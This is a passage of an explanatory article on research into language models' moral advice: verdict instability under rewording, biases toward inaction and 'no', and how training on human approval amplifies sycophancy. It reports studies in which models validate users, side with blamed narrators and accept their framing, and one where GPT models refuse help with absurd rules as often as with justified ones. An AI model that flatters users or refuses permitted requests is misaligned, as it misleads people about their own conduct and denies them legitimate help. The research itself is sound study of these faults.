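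A fifth model then rewrote each post in 11 ways, such as changing the weather, adding a remark that friends took the narrator's side, or retelling the story in the third person. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. For a smaller set of posts, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the text. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

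| Change | All four models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edit | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Persuasive remark | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| New point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Instructions move to a separate system message | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| No instructions, so the model gives free-form advice | 55.0% | 47.0% |

Models also sometimes give different verdicts on identical text. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times, the verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases, so they consider the changes after trivial edits to be largely within the range of this noise. That is less convincing for GPT-4.1, whose three verdicts differed for only 3.9% of posts. A single rerun of the same text should have changed the verdict even less often, since three runs offer more chances to disagree, but trivial edits changed it 7.3% of the time. One kind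 of edit removed a sentence, which may occasionally have mattered. Still, GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, does seem to have reacted on rare occasions to details that should have made no difference.

Rewriting the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, which may be partly justified, since a reader might reasonably trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending himself. But rewriting them in the first person changed 21.3%, although the original posts were already in the first person. These new versions differed mainly in dropping the forum's language and ending with "Am I at fault?" The models may associate the forum's phrases with its usual verdicts, in which case removing the phrases would be expected to change the models' verdicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe instructions tailored to each format, and changes to the instructions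 can alter verdicts on their own.

In one post, a man says his girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". His behavior toward her was the same in both versions. His confidence might tell us something about his character, but it can hardly change whether the nudge was wrong. The effect was unusually large in this example. Across all the posts, this kind of remark raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

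The models' verdicts changed most when they received a post with no instructions. The share of cases in which they blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% under the standard instructions to 9.2% without them, and they gave no verdict in another 21%. These figures are imprecise because a model had to classify the free-form advice, and two people who classified a sample agreed only 66% of the time. But the drop is large, so a model's verdicts on a structured test may be a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation.

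Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent. In a set of four models that included o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, the verdict changed 19.4% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test people on the same variations, so we can't say whether a person would have been more consistent.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences can't be upheld, because those findings partly reflected how researchers had presented the options.

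### Emotional distractions and a preference for "no"

Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant anecdotes shifted a small model's choices, took their distractions from research in moral psychology. They collected 60 texts and images that might affect someone's mood but have no bearing on the dilemma. The unpleasant ones were especially likely to push models toward immoral choices. Shaw and colleagues take this to support a situationist view of models, in which behavior depends more on circumstances than on stable values. Psychologists first proposed situationism about people, so the finding doesn't by itself show that models differ from people.

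In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. The models in the study's preprint included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting.

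In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also leaned toward answering "no", while people did not. For example, an engineer who discovers that a colleague falsified a safety test might ask a model whether she should report him, or whether she should keep quiet. A model with this bias may answer "no" to either question, so she could get opposite advice depending on which one she asks. PsyPost reports that both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from the same Reddit forum.

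The strong preference for inaction is the less damaging of the two biases. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so this preference might be a defensible moral view, even if it is stronger than most people's. The other bias produces contradictory advice, such as telling the engineer both to report her colleague and not to, which nobody can defend.

These results count against the simplest version of the idea that models reproduce common opinion, because a model that copied typical answers would be about as altruistic as people and would not have a bias that people lack. But the results also don't support the idea that the models weighed the facts carefully, because at least some of their answers depended on patterns in the wording that neither a typical person nor a good adviser would follow.

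### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current tests can't establish moral competence, which means producing good answers because of the considerations that make them good. They distinguish this from moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham magazine UAB Reporter (2026) that claims about models' "moral expertise" assume more than an ability to give plausible-sounding advice.

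Haas and colleagues call their first difficulty the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The problem is worse when test cases overlap with the training data, so Haas and colleagues want new cases designed to catch a model that guesses the expected answer. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a man who is both a child's father and its biological half-brother, which could happen if his own father donated sperm to him and his wife. A model that relied on the case's resemblance to incest might object to it on those grounds, although no relatives have had sex.

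The second difficulty is that a model has to respond to the morally relevant details and ignore the rest. In May's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A test should therefore vary both kinds of detail. If it varied only the day, a model that always recommended honesty would get full marks, even though it would be wrong about the surprise party. The tests of rewording and emotional distraction mostly vary details that should not matter, so a model could pass them by being rigid.

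Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms differ between cultures. They doubt that a clever test can solve this problem and suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations.

The survey by Snoswell and colleagues supports the complaint about existing tests. Of the 69 papers, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers or an expert's verdict. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. In 33 papers the researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none of the 69 investigated whether a model's justification was the basis of its verdict. A model could give the popular verdict first and then produce the reasons that usually accompany it.

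Snoswell and colleagues think that searching for correct verdicts is mostly a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would instead ask whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Evaluations would then no longer penalize models for giving respectable minority views. But someone would still have to decide which verdicts are reasonable, and ethicists and lay raters might disagree about that too.

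Lazar describes two experiments that vary a morally relevant feature. In one, he and his colleagues wrote 100 series of seven statements in which such a feature increases step by step. For example, an act saves one person, then ten, then a hundred. A model repeatedly chose between these statements and unrelated ones. If the model gives weight to the feature, it should choose a statement more often as the feature increases. On this measure of coherence, the best models scored between 70% and 80%, while GLM 4.5 Base, which hasn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored 10%. This suggests that coherent preferences don't come from predicting text alone, although base models are also bad at following instructions, which may account for some of the gap.

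In the other, users asked for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, while in other cases a refusal would have been justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. Lazar attributes the GPT models' results to their training rather than a lack of ability. If he is right, performance can also understate competence, since a model might recognize that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help.

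Even stable preferences wouldn't settle whether a model is competent. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, put five moral questions to 39 models in 161 rounds, changing the available combinations of answers each time. A model that prefers one combination to another in one round should not contradict that preference in a later round. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of randomly generated sets of answers. Chance would produce about two such models, so some of the seven probably had fairly stable preferences. But Seror warns that this stability may be mimicry, because a model could consistently imitate one moral outlook from its training text.

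### Learning morality from other people

People also learn morality from others. A child usually hears that promises matter long before she can say why, and most adults would struggle to name a moral belief they worked out alone. Lazar thinks that models have picked up deep moral understanding by learning to predict text, as they did much of their other knowledge. He also notes that the training text contains a lot of bad moral reasoning. A model that merely echoed that text would presumably repeat more of the bad reasoning than current models do, so something in the training must favor the better reasoning.

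People's moral judgments also depend on wording. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes psychological research showing that these judgments shift with how outcomes are framed, how emotional a case is and how close people are to those involved. Even philosophers' judgments depend on the order of the cases. If changing an answer for a bad reason were enough to show a lack of moral competence, hardly anyone would be morally competent.

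This reply is a fair answer to the finding about omission bias, because people share that bias. It doesn't answer the finding about the lean toward "no", because Cheung and colleagues tested people on the same dilemmas and people didn't lean that way. We can't tell whether the reply applies to the Reddit posts until someone shows people the different versions.

The origin of an answer also doesn't determine whether it is right. Suppose a model generates a reply telling the woman caring for her father that his forgetting her promise doesn't release her from it, and does so only because the same point appeared in a hundred essays in its training data. The point is still correct, and she can check the reasoning herself. For a person who reads one reply and thinks about it, the distinction between performance and competence may matter very little.

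The origin of a model's answers matters more when nobody will check each one. May and his co-authors mention the allocation of organ transplants, where a hospital would need to know how a model will handle patients who don't resemble any case in its tests. A model that repeats sound advice about familiar cases could fail badly on unfamiliar ones. A good reply to a letter is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar cases if it may have read the published answer. A good reply to one of the unpublished vignettes that Kilov and colleagues used is somewhat better evidence. The best evidence would be that the model changes its recommendation when, and only when, a relevant fact changes.

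## What happens when models are trained on approval

People's ratings can also change how later models answer. The usual way to train a chatbot on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters overlook or enjoy a fault in a moral response, the chatbot may show that fault more often after training.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Suppose a man tells his parents that his brother lost his job, even though the brother had asked him not to. The brother stops speaking to him, and the man asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. One response reads, "You acted out of love, and in time your brother will see that." Another reads, "You broke a confidence. Apologize, and ask him what he wants you to tell your parents now."

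Developers show raters many such pairs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a number. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model that Kilov and colleagues also used, in which the gap between two responses' numbers is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

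original probability × exp(β × reward),

where β is larger when the developers push harder for reward and penalize change less.

Suppose that before training, the chatbot reassures the man half the time and criticizes him the other half, and that 55% of raters prefer the reassurance. The reward gap is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, so training multiplies the odds of reassurance by exp(0.20β).

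| β | Chance that the chatbot reassures |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

With β at 1, the chatbot reassures people as often as raters preferred reassurance. With higher values, it reassures people more often than that. The raters were almost evenly split, and perhaps none of them would want a chatbot that reassures nearly everyone, but nobody asked them. Delphi's developers trained it to match workers' answers, and a model trained that way would have reassured people 55% of the time.

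A fault that raters miss can spread in the same way. Suppose the reassuring responses also tend to claim that parents have a right to know such things. If no rater questions the claim, it doesn't lower those responses' ratings, and training makes it more common along with the reassurance. A missed fault that was equally common in popular and unpopular responses would stay as common as it was.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with exp(β × reward) among the original model's responses. They also show that the size of the increase depends on how common the behavior was before training. If the chatbot had reassured the man only 1% of the time, training with the same raters and a β of 10 would raise that to 7%.

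Average ratings can be misleading when developers optimize strongly for approval. Suppose nine in ten flattering responses are clumsy and get a reward of 0, while the tenth is charming and gets 3. Every critical response gets 0.5. Flattery has the lower average reward (0.3), and under weak optimization (β = 0.2) it becomes slightly rarer. But under strong optimization (β = 3), a chatbot that started out flattering 50% of the time does so about 99% of the time, almost always charmingly.

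All of this depends on raters having the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that this caused the models' behavior to drift in every setup they tried. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and it is harder to say when a model has agreed too much with someone who is unsure whether he wronged his brother.

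### How often models side with the user

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a response as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's "face" too much. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A response might protect it too much by comforting the user without any criticism, by hedging, or by accepting a doubtful assumption in the question.

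Researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,027 requests for personal advice. GPT-4o then checked each response for behaviors such as emotional validation, and agreed with human annotators at least 83% of the time. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of their responses, compared with 22% for people who had answered the same questions. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of their responses, compared with 60% for people.

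Some of this material came from Howe's study, in which raters preferred ChatGPT's advice to columnists' advice, so the validation may be part of what those raters liked. But validation isn't always a fault, and Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct.

For a clearer standard, they used posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the top comment blamed the poster. In one, the poster couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. A human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of these posts, with a range from 18% to 65%.

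*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger study published later in *Science*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that GPT-5 was also tested. The study measured how often a model explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, excluding responses that neither approved nor disapproved.

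| Material | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts that the community blamed | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 47% | not reported |

The abstract's claim that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people seems to refer to percentage points, since the human rate was zero and nothing can be 49% more than that. The rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts where the community had blamed the poster, though an individual reader would sometimes have sided with the poster. Cheng and colleagues report that their result holds against other baselines, including judgments by online workers, but these are also lay opinions.

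Another test doesn't rely on the community's verdict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides. In tests of this kind, a model counts as sycophantic if it says the narrator is not at fault in both posts. This catches a model that sides with whoever is talking, but it can also penalize a reasonable one. Sometimes neither person is at fault, and a model that can answer only "at fault" or "not at fault" would be right to clear both.

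### How people rated flattery, and what it did to them

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with US participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of them in a preprint with the same title. In the experiments with hypothetical conflicts, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed but GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the live experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticize what they had done.

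The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the chatbot endorsed the participant's behavior.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
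| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who read or received an endorsement thought the response was better and were less willing to apologize or change their behavior. Those who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

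Style explains little here, although it is one of the main rival explanations of GPT-4's high ratings against undergraduates. A warm tone did not significantly change perceived quality, participants' belief that they were right, or their willingness to repair. The "human" label raised perceived quality by 0.64 points, but endorsement affected people about as much under either label. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking raters directly whether a response is fair may not expose flattery.

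These raters had much more at stake than those who scored advice to a stranger. Aharoni's participants had no reason to feel flattered by an explanation of why robbery is wrong. But people who give feedback on their own conversations with a chatbot are in much the same position as the live-chat participants.

This is good evidence that people can approve of bad advice, at least if the Reddit community was right about the imagined conflicts. The evidence from the live chats is weaker because nobody judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. Ethicists did not assess the replies in any of the experiments. They might have found both kinds poor, since one was designed to endorse the participant's behavior and the other to disapprove of it. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so the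 difference in willingness to repair could come from flattery lowering it, criticism raising it, or both.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without advice, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, supporting public policies and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in some cases, discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The effect was no different in moral tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery.

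Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This could still be consistent with Cheng's result, because Cheng compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with an extremely agreeable one. People may prefer some flattery to criticism but dislike too much of it. If so, training on their approval would push a chatbot toward the amount they like best rather than ever more flattery, though that amount could still be too much for the man who needs to apologize to his brother.

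### Does the flattery come from raters?

Cheng and colleagues warn that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences. The table shows the models' average scores across four of Cheng's measures of social sycophancy.

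| Model | After pretraining | After imitating examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found came before preference training. They also used two other benchmarks, one on factual questions and one on opinions. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples probably matters more than raters' preferences.

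This result makes it risky to blame preference training for a model's flattery without checking the earlier stages. It doesn't refute the arithmetic of amplification, because the effect depends on how biased the preference data is, and other companies' data may be more biased. Human approval could also influence a model before preference training. If existing chatbots wrote some of the example answers, a new model could pick up the tastes of those chatbots' raters by imitation, and comparing the stages would not reveal it.

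### Rewarding arguments instead of approval

If raters' approval is an unreliable reward, one alternative is to reward good arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels, in which a larger version of Gemma found cases where two duties conflict. A logic program checked the larger model's formal version of each case and confirmed that a person could fulfill either duty but not both. Without this check, the model being trained might have earned rewards by proposing an easy compromise. Each dilemma came with five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian ethics or care ethics, and the model had to argue from the one it was given.

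For each dilemma and framework, the model wrote eight arguments. It then compared all 28 pairs of its own arguments twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers turned these comparisons into a reward, added a penalty for length, and trained the model to write more arguments like the ones it had chosen.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had already rated. When it preferred the same argument regardless of which was shown first, it agreed with the crowd 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93% where the crowd had a strong preference but only 55%, close to chance, where the crowd was nearly split. The judge had no stable preference on a third of the pairs, so out of every hundred it chose the crowd's favorite about 52 times and the other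 argument about 14 times. They write that it rates arguments "like human annotators", which is fair only for the pairs it could decide.

They also compared a judge with three experts in argument quality, who were not ethicists. The judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, this judge was the larger Gemma model, which did not supply the reward.

The training made the model use words such as "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. The researchers then tested the model on new material.

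| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous case changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model's verdicts were firmer and more stable, but no better. It was as likely as before to take the narrator's side, and slightly more likely to accept the user's assumptions. Suppose the man asks, "How do I get my brother to stop punishing me for being honest?" An adviser should notice that he also broke a promise to stay silent. A model that accepts his framing might tell him firmly that he must stand by his honesty.

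De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the question. This is plausible because the training dilemmas came with fixed facts and an assigned framework, so the model had little to gain from questioning either. A test without any training is also consistent with this explanation. When the researchers gave the original model four well-chosen examples of how to answer, its verdicts became even more stable and it sided with both narrators less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. They did not test the explanation directly.

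Framing acceptance increased only slightly, by 2.3 points, or by 4.3 when the larger Gemma model scored the same responses. The researchers trained only one size of model, ran each version of the training once, and had no human ratings of the trained model's arguments. The drop in accuracy on fables matters less for moral advice than it may seem, since finding the moral of a fable is partly a reading task. Still, a rater who likes clear, confident advice would probably prefer the trained model, and a test that only swapped the order of the options would have missed its faults.

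### Ethicists as a source of feedback

None of these researchers trained a model on ethicists' ratings, so their results don't show whether that would produce a different model. MedEthEx, the early system that learned from one professional's judgments, shows that an expert can supply the training cases, but it had no counterpart trained on lay judgments. To test the difference directly, researchers could have ethicists and lay raters choose between the same pairs of responses, train one copy of a model on each group's choices, and then show both copies' advice to new panels of ethicists and lay raters.

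Training on approval could turn even a modest disagreement between lay raters and ethicists into a large difference in a chatbot's behavior. Suppose 55% of lay raters but only 45% of ethicists prefer a response that reassures the man. An expert panel as small as the one at Wharton would almost certainly fail to detect that difference. But if developers trained two copies of the same chatbot with a β of 10, the copy trained on lay ratings would reassure him 88% of the time, and the copy trained on ethicists' ratings would do so 12% of the time.

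Cost is an obstacle, but not an overwhelming one. At the Wharton panel's rate of roughly $25 per choice, 10,000 choices would cost about $250,000. Developers could instead use rubrics written by philosophers as the reward, but training wouldn't penalize faults that no criterion covers, just as it doesn't penalize faults that raters miss.

If Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy begins, ethicists might have more influence by writing or selecting the example answers that a model imitates early in training. Their choices between a model's responses may come too late if it already flatters people, although going by the arithmetic, strong preferences and heavy optimization could still change a lot.

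Training on ethicists' choices would also amplify the majority's beliefs. Suppose a panel split 60 to 40 between two responses because of the doctrine of double effect. A chatbot that gave each response half the time before training would give the majority's response about 98% of the time after training with a β of 10. A user who asked about bombing a weapons factory would rarely get the answer that 40% of the panel preferred.
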